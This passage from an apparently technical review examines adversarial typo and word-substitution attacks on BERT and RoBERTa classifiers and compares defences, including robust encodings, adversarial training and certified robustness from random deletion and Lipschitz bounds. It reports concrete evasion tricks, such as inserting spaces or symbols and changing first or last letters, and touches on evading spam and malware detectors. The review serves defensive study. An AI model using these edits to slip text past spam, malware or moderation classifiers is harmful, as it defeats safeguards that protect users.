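A word here is anything between two spaces. The table gives Charmer's success rates on SST in per cent with all five rules applied, with only one lifted, and with none applied.

| Rules | BERT with word recogniser | BERT with robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five apply | 70.34 | 0.96 |
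| Short words allowed | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| Repeated edits to a word allowed | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| Last character allowed | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| First character allowed | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Other characters allowed | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| None applies | 100.00 | 100.00 |

With the encodings, BERT labelled 732 of the 872 test sentences correctly (83.94%). Charmer changed the label of seven of those 732 under the five rules, and of 718 when it could use characters other than lowercase letters.

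The guarantee that Jones and colleagues gave still holds, but it covers a much smaller set of typos than an attacker can type. Their exact check allows one typo per word, using lowercase letters and leaving the first and last characters alone. All the large increases in the table come from edits outside that set. In their own tests on SST, permitted typos could change the label of about 3% of correctly labelled reviews, and the 0.96% that the new search finds on a newly trained copy is consistent with this.

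The recogniser had no robustness guarantee, and the five rules did not protect it. With a clean accuracy of 88.53% and an attack success rate of 70.34%, the model still classified only about 26% of the reviews correctly under attack. Pruthi and colleagues had measured 75.0% accuracy after one edit and 68.0% after two. Charmer could make up to ten edits and replace a letter with any other, not just a neighbour on the keyboard, so a better search does not explain the whole drop. One successful edit that obeyed all five rules changed "astounding" to "antounding", which the recogniser read as "annoying".

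Without the rules, Charmer needed 1.28 edits on average against the recogniser, compared with 1.47 against BERT alone. The recogniser therefore seems to have made BERT slightly easier to fool, although the averages cover somewhat different sets of sentences. Spaces were especially effective. Changing "charming" to "ch rming" takes one substitution, but both defences treat the pieces as separate words. The recogniser turned them into "cold running", and the encodings turned "asto nding" into "also nothing".

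The pattern held on other tasks. On MNLI, Charmer's success rate against the encodings was 2.93% under the five rules, 75.26% when it could change last characters, 82.87% when it could change first characters and 96.63% when it could use other characters. On QNLI, the rates were 1.05%, 54.99%, 67.32% and 94.62%. Allowing edits to short words on QNLI lowered the success rate from 1.05% to 0.79%, even though every attack allowed before was still allowed. This difference of two texts comes from shortcuts in the search and could not occur with an exhaustive search.

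Even without any rules, Charmer succeeded against the encodings on only 65.93% of RTE texts. This lower success rate means little, because clean accuracy on RTE was 48.74%, no better than guessing.

### Would readers or filters stop these edits?

The rules were meant to keep misspelled words readable. If the attacker can change any letter, a word may turn into a different word, and the original label may no longer be correct. Charmer has no check against this, unlike the HotFlip experiments.

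Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that an attack can lose the meaning of one word if it keeps the meaning of the whole sentence. This is often plausible. A reader who sees "a ch rming and often affecting journey" is unlikely to take it for a bad review. But other examples from their appendix support the objection. One MNLI attack turned "likes" into "Yikes" in "Everyone really likes the newest benefits". Another turned "are not able to be searched" into "are Got able to be searched", which removes the negation and may well change the right answer in a task about whether one sentence contradicts another.

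They estimated the change in meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors and scores identical sentences at 1. In attacks on the recogniser, the average similarity was 0.90 without the rules and 0.85 with them, probably because the freer attack needed fewer edits. By this measure, the looser edits did no extra harm to meaning. But the encoder is itself a neural network and may misread misspelled text, and an average can hide individual sentences in which a "not" disappeared. They report no test with human readers, so the share of attacks that kept the correct label is unknown, though it would have to be very low to restore the encodings' earlier result.

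A developer might instead clean the text before it reaches the defence. Converting capitals to lowercase would help little on SST, because its sentences are already in lower case and Charmer, which used only characters found in the test data, apparently could not use capitals there.

A filter that removes symbols and digits from inside words should help more. If the attacker inserts an apostrophe into "yet" to make "ye't", the filter restores the original. If the attacker replaces an inner letter with a symbol, the filter leaves a word with one inner letter missing, which the encodings already cover. The filter would bring every symbol edit back within the guarantee, as long as the other four rules hold. It would have to treat genuine apostrophes and hyphens the same way in training and use, and it would need a rule for accented letters, since one attack on "charming" began the word with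 "æ".

No character filter can tell whether the space in "no an" belongs there or has replaced the "l" in "nolan". Abad Rocamora and colleagues do not break down the 98.09% by character, so it is unclear how much a filter would recover and how much the attack would achieve with spaces alone. On an undefended BERT, symbols that the tokenizer could not read made almost no difference. Without them, Charmer's success rate on QNLI was still 97.68%.

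The tests with edits to first and last letters show the defence's limits more clearly, because the attacker used only lowercase letters and a filter for case or symbols would not have helped. An attacker who could also edit first letters succeeded on 88.93% of the reviews the model had labelled correctly, which left an accuracy of about 9%. When the attacker could edit last letters instead of first letters, accuracy was about 24%.

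Jones and colleagues' method could handle typos in first and last letters if someone rebuilt the groups to include them, but many more words would then share a typo. "Bat", "cat" and "hat" all become "at" when the first letter disappears, so the method would have to merge them or accept several possible codes for each. Accuracy on clean text, already about ten points below that of ordinary BERT, would probably fall further. Spacing errors are harder still, because the codes depend on where each word begins and ends.

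### Training on characters and training on words

Adversarial training doesn't depend on a list of words or on where the spaces are. Abad Rocamora and colleagues fine-tuned one version of BERT on SST using Charmer, limited to one edit, to generate the attacks during training. For comparison, they trained another version with TextGrad, a 2023 attack that replaces whole tokens. Both versions used TRADES, a training objective from work on images that rewards accuracy on clean inputs and penalises predictions that change under attack. They trained each version from five random starting points, with one pass through the training data each time.

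They measured robustness to character changes using Charmer limited to one edit, and robustness to word changes using TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with similar ones. The accuracies under attack below are not in their paper. Each is approximately the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

All figures are percentages, and the numbers after ± are the spread over the five runs.

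| Training | Clean accuracy | Success, one character | Accuracy, one character | Success, words | Accuracy, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43 | 64.02 | 33 | 95.16 | 4 |
| Against character edits | 87.20 ± 1.34 | 20.34 ± 1.17 | 69 | 95.17 ± 1.15 | 4 |
| Against token replacements | 80.94 ± 0.60 | 67.34 ± 4.87 | 26 | 71.36 ± 3.63 | 23 |

Training against character edits more than doubled accuracy under a one-character attack but lowered accuracy on clean text by about five points. The 36-point gain is far larger than the spread between runs. It is also much larger than the 1.2 points Pruthi and colleagues gained when the attacker could choose among all four of their kinds of edit. They added successful attacks to the training set in rounds, whereas here the search for attacks was part of the training objective. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the permitted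 edits.

It did not protect against word replacement attacks, which still succeeded 95% of the time. Training against token replacements raised accuracy under word replacement from about 4% to 23%, but clean accuracy fell by more than 11 points.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also conclude that training against token-level attacks makes BERT more vulnerable to character edits, because the attack's success rate rose by 3.32 points. The spread over the five runs is 4.87 points, which is larger than the rise. If that figure is a standard deviation, the average of the five runs has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the rise is about one and a half times that. The success rate for ordinary training is reported without a spread. The clean accuracy for ordinary training matches that of the ready-made BERT model they used elsewhere, so the result probably comes from a single model that other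 people had trained with different settings. This evidence is too weak to establish that the success rate rose.

The fall in accuracy under attack from 33% to 26% has a firmer basis, but about four of those seven points come from sentences that the model got wrong before any attack. If the attack's success rate had stayed at 64.02%, the lower clean accuracy alone would have reduced accuracy under attack to about 29%.

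Accuracy during training is separate evidence of a conflict. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the models every 100 steps. When they trained against token attacks, accuracy under word replacement kept improving, but accuracy under character edits rose for about the first 400 steps and then lost part of that gain. Accuracy on clean text rose and fell at the same points, so the decline may reflect general damage to the classifier as much as a specific conflict between typos and word replacements. When they trained against character attacks, accuracy on clean text and under character edits rose throughout.

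They take this as a sign that robustness to character changes conflicts less with clean accuracy than robustness to word changes does. That may be true, but the two attacks differed greatly in strength. The character attack changed one character per sentence, while TextGrad changed about 22 on average when they ran it against ordinary BERT on SST. A character attack with a comparable number of edits might well have reduced clean accuracy more.

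### Why the errors came back

Defences that looked strong in one paper failed in the next for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Robust encodings collapsed when only the permitted edits changed and the classifier, the codes and the search stayed the same. The earlier tests restricted edits too narrowly and excluded the harmful ones, so better search or longer training wouldn't have revealed the problem. Fixing this requires a wider threat model, in proofs as much as in experiments.

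A weak search can hide errors even when the permitted edits stay the same. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also built a version of Charmer that uses gradients. It gives every candidate sentence a weight, adjusts the weights to raise the loss, and picks the sentence with the largest weight. On RTE, this version succeeded against BERT on 72.64% of texts, and the original on 97.01%. A developer using only the gradient version would have thought that 27% of the correctly labelled texts were safe, when at most 3% were. Huang and colleagues had found the same problem in 2019 through exhaustive checks.

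Adversarial training can make a model look more robust than it is when the attack used to test it is weak. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a classifier of handwritten digits against several gradient-based attacks. It seemed to resist them, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that did not use gradients. Training had worked partly by making the network's gradients misleading. Charmer uses only the classifier's scores, so misleading gradients would not stop it.

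A mismatch between training and test edits is a different problem, because the defence does work against the edits it was trained on. Training BERT on character edits cut the success rate of Charmer, a character-level attack, by more than two thirds, but did not help against TextFooler, which replaces whole words. Belinkov and Bisk's translation models showed the same pattern in 2017 with keyboard errors and scrambled words. A developer can train on more kinds of edit, but may not get the full benefit of each.

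Tramèr and Boneh proved for a simple case that a classifier can't always be robust to two kinds of attack at once. Suppose one strong feature usually matches the label, and many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it. An attacker who can shift every feature by a tiny amount can reverse the weak features but hardly move the strong one, so a robust classifier should rely on the strong feature. If the attacker can instead make a larger change to a single feature, they can reverse the strong one. The sum of the weak features barely changes, so the classifier should rely on that sum. Every classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing. The proof concerns numerical features and does not show that typos and word replacements conflict in this way.

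In one set of experiments on images, training against several attacks at once usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against each attack alone. Combining two classifiers that each resist one attack may produce a classifier that resists neither.

Further training can also undo a model's existing robustness, as the fall after 400 steps suggests. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, found a clearer case when they tested image classifiers against 32 attacks of five types. Training against strong elastic distortions, which bend parts of an image, generally improved accuracy against them but lowered it against all the other types. They saw this effect only because they had varied the size of the changes, so they recommend testing several types and sizes. For text, this means repeating the earlier typo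 tests after each further round of training.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues regard character-level adversarial training as more promising than spelling correction or encodings. Their result partly supports this, but it covers only one edit, found by the same search in training and testing. Ordinary BERT withstood a single edit on 36% of the reviews it had labelled correctly, but on none when Charmer could make up to ten edits. The researchers do not report how fast the adversarially trained model's accuracy falls with a second or third edit.

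Even at one edit, the 69% is accuracy under attack, not robust accuracy. Trying every single edit on all 872 sentences is feasible, at about ten million runs, and the undefended BERT was tested this way at every slot. At two edits, the same check could take more than 100 billion runs, so a guarantee would need a method that covers the possible edits without trying them all.

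## Certificates from random deletion, 2023–2025

Randomized smoothing can give a guarantee for several edits without trying every altered text and without analysing the calculations inside the network. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote. If a small edit leaves most of the copies unaffected, it can't move the vote very far. Researchers had applied this to images by adding random noise, and to text by replacing or masking random words, which protected only against substitutions. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, deleted tokens instead and proved a guarantee that also covers insertions and deletions. The first author, Zhuoqun Huang, led two later papers that brought the method to ordinary text. (The 2019 proofs for keyboard typos came from a different Huang.)

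### Voting on shortened copies

The method is called randomized deletion, and it has three steps:

1. Delete each token with probability $p$, independently of the others, and keep the remaining tokens in order.
2. Run a classifier on the shortened copy and record the label.
3. Repeat this many times with new random deletions, and predict the label with the most votes.

The classifier can have any design because the proof uses only its votes. Ordinary classifiers tend to do badly on text that is missing most of its tokens, so Huang and colleagues trained theirs on shortened texts.

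Suppose each word is a token, and an attacker changes "send money now" to "send m0ney now". The longest common subsequence of the two texts, which is the longest list of tokens that occurs in both in the same order, is "send now". If the deletions remove "money" from the original and "m0ney" from the altered text, the copies of both are random selections from "send now". When each word is deleted with probability $p=0.9$, the copy "now" arises in this way with probability $0.9\times0.9\times0.1=0.081$ from either text. The changed word is missing from 90% of the copies of each text, and these copies give the classifier no way to distinguish the two texts.

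The same reasoning works for $r$ substitutions. The deletions remove all $r$ changed tokens with probability $p^r$, in the original and in the altered text alike. Let $a$ be a label's share of the votes among these common copies, and let $b$ and $b'$ be its shares among the remaining copies of the original and the altered text. Its total shares are

$$\mu=p^r a+(1-p^r)\,b,\qquad \mu'=p^r a+(1-p^r)\,b'.$$

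The first term is the same in both. At worst, the label wins all the remaining copies of the original ($b=1$) and none of the altered text's ($b'=0$), so

$$\mu'\ge\mu-(1-p^r).$$

With two labels, the winner needs half of the votes. If $m$ is a lower bound on its share for the original text, it stays ahead as long as $m-(1-p^r)$ is above one half. Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius, where the brackets mean the whole part of the number:

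$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-m)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

For $p=0.9$ and $m=0.95$, this is $\log 0.55/\log 0.9=5.67$, so the certificate covers five edits. The table shows how the guarantee runs out.

| Edits | Share of copies without any changed token | Lowest possible vote, starting from 95% | Lowest possible vote, starting from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 67.9% | 72.9% |
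| 5 | 59.0% | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 48.1% | 53.1% |
| 7 | 47.8% | 42.8% | 47.8% |

Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only six, so the deletion rate limits how large the radius can be, no matter how good the classifier is.

The true radius may be larger than the certified one. The standard proof for images identifies the exact worst case, but Huang and colleagues found that approach intractable for edit distance, so they used a looser bound.

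### Why deletion is enough

A defence can protect against insertions and substitutions by deleting tokens alone. The proof only requires that two similar texts produce similar collections of copies, which deletion achieves. Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that the defence must insert and substitute tokens itself.

If an attacker inserts $r$ tokens, random deletion removes all of them with probability $p^r$, leaving an ordinary shortened copy of the original. The label therefore receives at least $p^r\mu$ of the votes. If the attacker deletes $r$ tokens, the altered text is itself the common subsequence, and the label's share is at least $1-(1-\mu)/p^r$. With $\mu=95\%$ and $p=0.9$, the guaranteed share after five edits is 92% for deletions, 56% for insertions and 54% for substitutions. Substitutions are the worst case because each one removes an original token and adds a foreign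 one. A mixture of edits does no more damage than the same number of substitutions, so the substitution formula covers every text within that Levenshtein distance.

Deletion also makes the copies shorter, which saves computing time.

### What the confidence level means

The exact share $\mu$ depends on every possible pattern of deletions. A text of 20 tokens has about a million patterns, and one of 100 tokens has about $10^{30}$. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate the share from a random sample. They use one set of copies to choose the label and a separate set to calculate a lower bound on its share. If 3,825 of 4,000 copies (95.6%) vote for the label, the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 95%.

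A 95% confidence level means that if someone repeated the whole procedure on the same text with new random deletions, the bound would be too high in at most 5% of the runs. It doesn't mean that 5% of attacks succeed, because when the bound is valid, the guarantee holds for every text within the radius, even against an attacker who knows the classifier and has unlimited computing power. Across 1,000 texts, one should expect up to 50 invalid bounds, but some of those texts would still be safe because of the slack in the proof.

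The guarantee also applies to the vote over all possible deletions, while a real system takes a new sample for each text. In the example, five edits could lower the label's true share to 54%. The majority would then be wrong about once in 200 attempts with a sample of 1,000 copies, and about once in five with a sample of 100.

### The price for short texts

With a deletion probability of $p=0.9$, a 20-token sentence shrinks to two tokens on average, and about 12% of its copies are empty. Only a tenth of the copies keep the word "not", so if the correct label depends on that word, the classifier's vote over the copies will often be wrong.

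This follows from the ceiling on the radius. A certificate for $r$ edits requires a deletion rate high enough to leave at most about $0.69\,n/r$ of a text's $n$ tokens on average. To certify edits to a tenth of the tokens, the classifier must therefore work from fewer than seven tokens on average, whether the text has 50 or 5,000. Long texts have an advantage because a radius of five or ten is a much smaller fraction of their length, and because they tend to contain more evidence for the correct label.

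Huang and colleagues first tested the method on Windows program files, which are very long sequences when each byte is a token. A network called MalConv classified the files as harmless or malicious. Without smoothing, its accuracy was 98.9% on a collection of files called Sleipnir2. The ceilings in the table come from the formula for a unanimous vote.

| Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
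|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 bytes | 13 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 |

The median radius was at or close to the ceiling at every deletion rate, so the vote was almost unanimous for at least half of the files. At a rate of 99.5%, the classifier received one byte in 200 and lost only 2.4 points of accuracy. Certified accuracy at 128 edits was 91%. Checking every file within 128 edits would take more than $10^{308}$ runs of the classifier. But a radius of 137 bytes was only about 0.06% of the length of a typical file. Accuracy fell further on another collection, VTFeed, where deleting 99% of the bytes lowered it from 98.9% to 86.9%.

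The malicious label needs more protection than the harmless one, because attackers want malicious files to pass as harmless and rarely want the opposite. Huang and colleagues therefore let the threshold for winning the vote differ between labels, as a spam filter could too. If a file counts as malicious once 5% of its copies receive that label, then at a deletion rate of 99.5% the ceiling rises from 138 to 597 bytes for malicious files and falls to 10 for harmless ones. In the experiments, adjusting the threshold raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy.

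### From malware to RoBERTa

Huang, Marchant and colleagues applied randomized deletion to text in *CERT-ED* (2024). They fine-tuned RoBERTa on copies of the training texts shortened by random deletion. They treated anything between two spaces as one token, so the certificates count changed words rather than individual typos.

They also derived a better radius for tasks with more than two labels. The 2023 formula uses only the winner's share, as if all other votes went to a single rival. The new one uses a lower bound $\mu_1$ on the winner's share and an upper bound $\mu_2$ on the runner-up's. Edits can lower the winner's share by at most $1-p^r$ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The winner therefore stays ahead if its lead is greater than $2(1-p^r)$, which gives

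$$r=\left\lfloor\log_p\Big(1-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}\Big)\right\rfloor.$$

If the winner gets 60% of the votes, the runner-up gets 10% and $p=0.9$, the certificate covers two edits, whereas the earlier formula would have covered one. The two formulas are the same when there are only two labels.

Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks: sorting news by topic (AG News), judging film reviews (IMDB), detecting spam emails (SpamAssassin), and recognising unreliable news (LUN) and satirical news (SatNews). They compared it with RanMASK, an earlier smoothing method that replaces random words with a mask token instead of deleting them and certifies only against substitutions. They used 1,000 copies of each text for the prediction and another 4,000 for the certificate. The table shows clean accuracy before the slash and the median certified radius, in words, after it.

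| Task | Average words | Deletion or masking rate | No smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.91% / 2 | 93.33% / 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 86.87% / 2 | 88.26% / 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.65% / 6 | 97.81% / 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 97.91% / 6 | 98.28% / 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 90.10% / 7 | 92.07% / 8 |

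If misclassified texts count as having a radius of zero, as in the group's 2025 paper, certified accuracy at the median radius is at least 50%. On that basis, the smoothed spam classifier labelled at least half of the test emails correctly, with a proof that no six word edits could change the label. Its clean accuracy was only 0.2 points below ordinary RoBERTa's. No earlier method in this line of work had given a pretrained language model so large a guarantee against all three kinds of edit.

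The method worked less well on film reviews. IMDB reviews are about as long as the emails, but their median radius was two instead of six, and clean accuracy fell by five points. Signs of spam or fake news appear throughout a text, while a review's verdict can depend on a single adjective. As with one-letter edits, a certificate for one changed word can also cover texts whose correct label has changed, so a large radius is not always desirable for short opinions.

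Raising the deletion rate makes the difference between tasks clearer. Each cell gives clean accuracy and the median radius.

| Deletion rate | AG News | IMDB | SpamAssassin | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.76% / 0 | 94.34% / 0 | 98.19% / 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 93.33% / 2 | 89.60% / 1 | 97.81% / 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.72% / 3 | 88.26% / 2 | 97.81% / 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 87.75% / 3 | 85.58% / 3 | 97.81% / 10 | 13 |
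| 99% | 25.05% / 0 | 68.02% / 6 | 84.19% / 25 | 68 |

The first row contains zeros because, at a deletion rate of 50%, certifying even one edit would require a unanimous vote, which no finite sample can prove. At 99%, about two thirds of the copies of an average news item were empty, and accuracy on AG News fell to the level of random guessing among four topics. Deleting 95% of the words in emails barely reduced accuracy, and their radius stayed at the ceiling up to a rate of 90%. For film reviews, disagreement among the copies limited the radius more than the formula did.

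### Counting the covered texts

RanMASK and CERT-ED had the same median radius on four of the five tasks, but equal radii aren't equivalent guarantees, because RanMASK's fails if an attacker inserts even one word. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared the number of texts each certificate covers, assuming a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. For LUN, the median was about $10^{34.5}$ for RanMASK and at least $10^{37.9}$ for CERT-ED. CERT-ED had both higher clean accuracy and a higher count on every task except AG News.

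On AG News with a rate of 90%, RanMASK did better, with a clean accuracy of 92.43% and a median radius of four. Masking preserves the length of a text and the positions of the remaining words, which may matter when few words are left, but in long texts the many mask tokens may confuse the classifier.

Another smoothing method, Text-CRS, offers certificates against inserted and deleted words, but Huang and colleagues left it out of the comparison. For a text of $n$ words, Text-CRS can certify changes that move words by at most $n$ places in total. Deleting the first word of a 20-word text moves the other 19 words by one place each and sends the resulting blank to the end, another 19 places. The total is 38, which exceeds the limit of 20. By this calculation, Text-CRS certifies no arbitrary insertion or deletion in a text of more than two words. Its certificates still hold for the smaller movements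 it was designed for.

### Smoothed classifiers under attack

A certificate covers a few changed words, but an attacker may change many more. Huang and colleagues therefore used five published methods to attack smoothed classifiers that had a deletion or masking rate of 90%, testing 1,000 texts per task. DeepWordBug makes typos in important words. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, BAE-I inserts them, and Clare can do both. The table shows accuracy under attack for DeepWordBug and Clare.

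| Task | DeepWordBug, no smoothing | DeepWordBug, RanMASK | DeepWordBug, CERT-ED | Clare, no smoothing | Clare, RanMASK | Clare, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43.5% | 47.7% | 56.9% | 29.5% | 77.3% | 67.9% |
| IMDB | 30.0% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 50.3% | 85.5% | 82.3% |
| SpamAssassin | 80.2% | 92.1% | 94.3% | 92.1% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| LUN | 78.5% | 90.5% | 93.3% | 91.5% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
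| SatNews | 61.4% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 93.2% |

Smoothing improved resistance to typos on every task, even though DeepWordBug could change more words than the certificates covered. On all five tasks, CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK under both attacks that replace words. Typos still cut CERT-ED's accuracy on AG News and IMDB from about 90% to between 50% and 57%.

The results for Clare are less reliable. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and running out of time counted as a failed attack. On SatNews, every Clare attack on a smoothed classifier ran out of time, so the 93.2% is the clean accuracy. The time limit also distorts the comparison with RanMASK, whose apparent advantage on AG News may come from being slower. CERT-ED works on shorter copies and runs faster, which gives an attacker more attempts. On AG News, Clare queried CERT-ED 8,891 times on average and RanMASK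 4,253 times.

To limit the computation the attacks needed, Huang and colleagues took the vote from only 100 copies. Some attacks may have succeeded because a close vote went the wrong way by chance, which a larger sample would usually have prevented.

They also gave CERT-ED altered texts that had fooled ordinary RoBERTa, to simulate an attacker without access to the smoothed classifier. CERT-ED correctly classified 81% of the DeepWordBug texts on AG News, 77% on IMDB and 93% on SpamAssassin. RanMASK did about as well on the first two tasks and slightly worse on the third.

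### Deleting more from longer texts

A single deletion rate suits some texts better than others. At 90%, a 50-word email shrinks to five words, while a 1,000-word email keeps 100, which is probably more than the classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the length $n$ of the text:

$$p(n)=\max\Big(p_{\min},\;1-\frac{k}{n}\Big).$$

Above a certain length, the copies then keep a fixed average of $k$ words. For IMDB with a minimum deletion rate of 90%, $k$ was 23. A 200-word review loses 90% of its words, a 460-word review 95%, and a 920-word review 97.5%.

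This complicates the proof, since an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. If a 500-word review loses five words, the rate falls from 95.40% to 95.35%. The original and altered texts still have copies in common, but the longer copies become more likely and the shorter ones less likely. The proof therefore assumes the worst case, in which the winning label's votes came from the copies whose probability falls most.

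The resulting bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence, so the method doesn't need to check individual texts. To certify ten edits, it checks the 66 ways of dividing them into insertions, deletions and substitutions. If the label remains the top prediction in all 66 cases, the method tries eleven edits.

A variant called AdaptDel+ chooses the deletion rates from data. It groups the training texts by length and, for each group, searches for the number of words to keep that gives the largest certified radius while holding certified accuracy above a set level. Huang and colleagues compared both versions with CERT-ED at a fixed rate of 90%. They replaced SatNews and AG News with Yelp, a set of reviews rated one to five stars. The cells show clean accuracy and the average certified radius.

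| Task | No smoothing | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, at least 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.25% | 58.57% / 0.75 | 56.98% / 0.99 | 56.22% / 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.48% | 88.26% / 2.35 | 87.99% / 2.86 | 88.06% / 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.02% | 97.81% / 5.03 | 97.73% / 6.25 | 96.93% / 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.16% | 98.20% / 4.94 | 97.88% / 5.65 | 95.09% / 10.69 |

Compared with CERT-ED, AdaptDel raised the average radius by 14% to 32% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Most of the improvement came from long texts, as intended. AdaptDel+ more than doubled the average radius on SpamAssassin and LUN, but hardly changed it on Yelp, where distinguishing three stars from four seems to require more words than the method leaves in the text. All the smoothed classifiers lost more than ten points of accuracy on Yelp, and their median radius there was zero.

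### Thirty orders of magnitude, or about five words

Huang and colleagues report a gain of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of texts that a certificate covers. On SpamAssassin, the median rose from about $10^{38.7}$ with CERT-ED to $10^{72.7}$ with AdaptDel+, and on LUN it rose from $10^{37.7}$ to $10^{66.9}$.

These numbers look enormous because a single edit can be made in so many ways. In a text of 200 tokens, an attacker can replace any token with any of about 50,000 others, which gives about ten million possible substitutions, and there are about as many insertions. Each further edit in the radius therefore multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly ten million, or seven orders of magnitude. A gain of 29 to 34 orders amounts to only four or five more edits, which is still a useful improvement on a radius of six.

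Much of the gain also comes from deleting more words, which a fixed rate can do too. According to the group's 2024 paper, CERT-ED with a 95% deletion rate already covered about $10^{67.0}$ texts on SpamAssassin and $10^{61.4}$ on LUN. AdaptDel+ improves on this by five to six orders of magnitude, less than one more edit would add, and its clean accuracy was about one point lower on both tasks. However, comparing medians understates the benefit of adapting to length, since the largest gains were on the longest texts.

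The larger certificates made no clear difference under attack. Huang and colleagues ran the five attacks on 200 texts from each of IMDB, LUN and SpamAssassin. Under DeepWordBug, AdaptDel and CERT-ED were both 54.0% accurate on film reviews and 94.5% accurate on emails. This is unsurprising, because the attacks search for changes that fool the classifier, and these changes can go well beyond the certified radius.

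The same test included FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that adds worst-case noise to the word vectors. FreeLB scored 94% on unaltered IMDB reviews, compared with 86% to 89% for AdaptDel. Its accuracy was 73.0% under BAE-I, which inserts words, and 48.5% under DeepWordBug, which adds typos, compared with 66.0% and 54.0% for AdaptDel. Under BERT-Attack, which replaces whole words, FreeLB fell to 6.0% while AdaptDel stayed at 57.5%. None of the five attacks caused a comparable drop in AdaptDel's accuracy.

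## Certificates from Lipschitz constants, 2025

Randomized deletion needs thousands of model runs for each text, and the sampling leaves a small risk that the bound is wrong. In 2025 Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced LipsLev, which certifies a text in one run without sampling. It limits in advance how far a single character edit can move a classifier's scores. If the winning label leads by more than a given number of edits could move the scores, that many edits cannot change the prediction.

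The lead of the winning label $y$ over its closest rival is called the margin:

$$g(S)=f(S)_y-\max_{\hat y\neq y}f(S)_{\hat y},$$

where $f(S)_y$ is the score that the classifier gives to label $y$ for the text $S$. Suppose that for any other text $S'$

$$|g(S)-g(S')|\le G\cdot d(S,S'),$$

where $d$ is the Levenshtein distance. The smallest number $G$ for which this always holds is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. Any larger number is also a valid limit, but a less useful one.

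Take a news item that scores 3.1 for world news, 0.6 for business, 0.2 for sport and −0.4 for science. The margin is 2.5. If $G=1$, the lead is still at least 1.5 after one edit and at least 0.5 after two, but a third edit could reverse it. The certified radius is therefore two, the margin divided by $G$ and rounded down:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{g(S)}{G}\right\rfloor.$$

(If the division leaves no remainder, the last edit could produce a tie, so the guarantee stops one edit earlier.)

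With $G=3$, the same margin would certify nothing. A confident prediction may therefore still be fragile, since a single edit can reverse even a large margin. Abad Rocamora and colleagues illustrate this with a version of BERT that sorts news. It classified "Elections in Spain" as world news with a probability close to 100%, but when they changed the first word to "E2lections", it gave science and technology a probability of 98.6%. When they replaced the "n" in "TensorFlow" with a space, it classified an item about software as sports news, with a probability of 99.7%.

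### A distance for sequences of vectors

To find $G$, LipsLev follows an edit through the network. The Levenshtein distance compares strings of characters, but after the first layer the text is a sequence of vectors, and two vectors can differ by a little or a lot. LipsLev therefore uses the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty), which comes from the study of time series. For two sequences of vectors $A=(a_1,a_2,\dots)$ and $B=(b_1,b_2,\dots)$, it is

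$$d_{\mathrm{ERP}}(A,B)=\min\begin{cases}\lVert a_1-b_1\rVert_p+d_{\mathrm{ERP}}(A_{2:},B_{2:})\\ \lVert a_1\rVert_p+d_{\mathrm{ERP}}(A_{2:},B)\\ \lVert b_1\rVert_p+d_{\mathrm{ERP}}(A,B_{2:}).\end{cases}$$

The three options are substitution, deletion and insertion, as in the Levenshtein distance, but the amount each adds to the distance now varies. A substitution adds the distance between the old and new vectors, and a deletion or insertion adds the length of the vector concerned. Once one sequence is empty, the remaining distance is the total length of the vectors left in the other.

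The number $p$ determines how to measure a vector's length. With $p=2$, the length is the ordinary straight-line length. With $p=1$, it is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and with $p=\infty$ it is the largest of those absolute values.

Suppose we represent each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in a position unique to that character. With $p=\infty$, every substitution, insertion and deletion counts as 1, so the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance. With $p=2$, an insertion still counts as 1, but a substitution counts as $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

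### One constant per layer

Each layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs. LipsLev works for convolutional classifiers. These slide filters along the text, add up the results over all positions and use the total to calculate a score for each label.

The first layer looks up a vector for each character. A single edit to the text changes the layer's output by at most its Lipschitz constant, which is the length of the longest character vector or the greatest distance between any two character vectors, whichever is larger.

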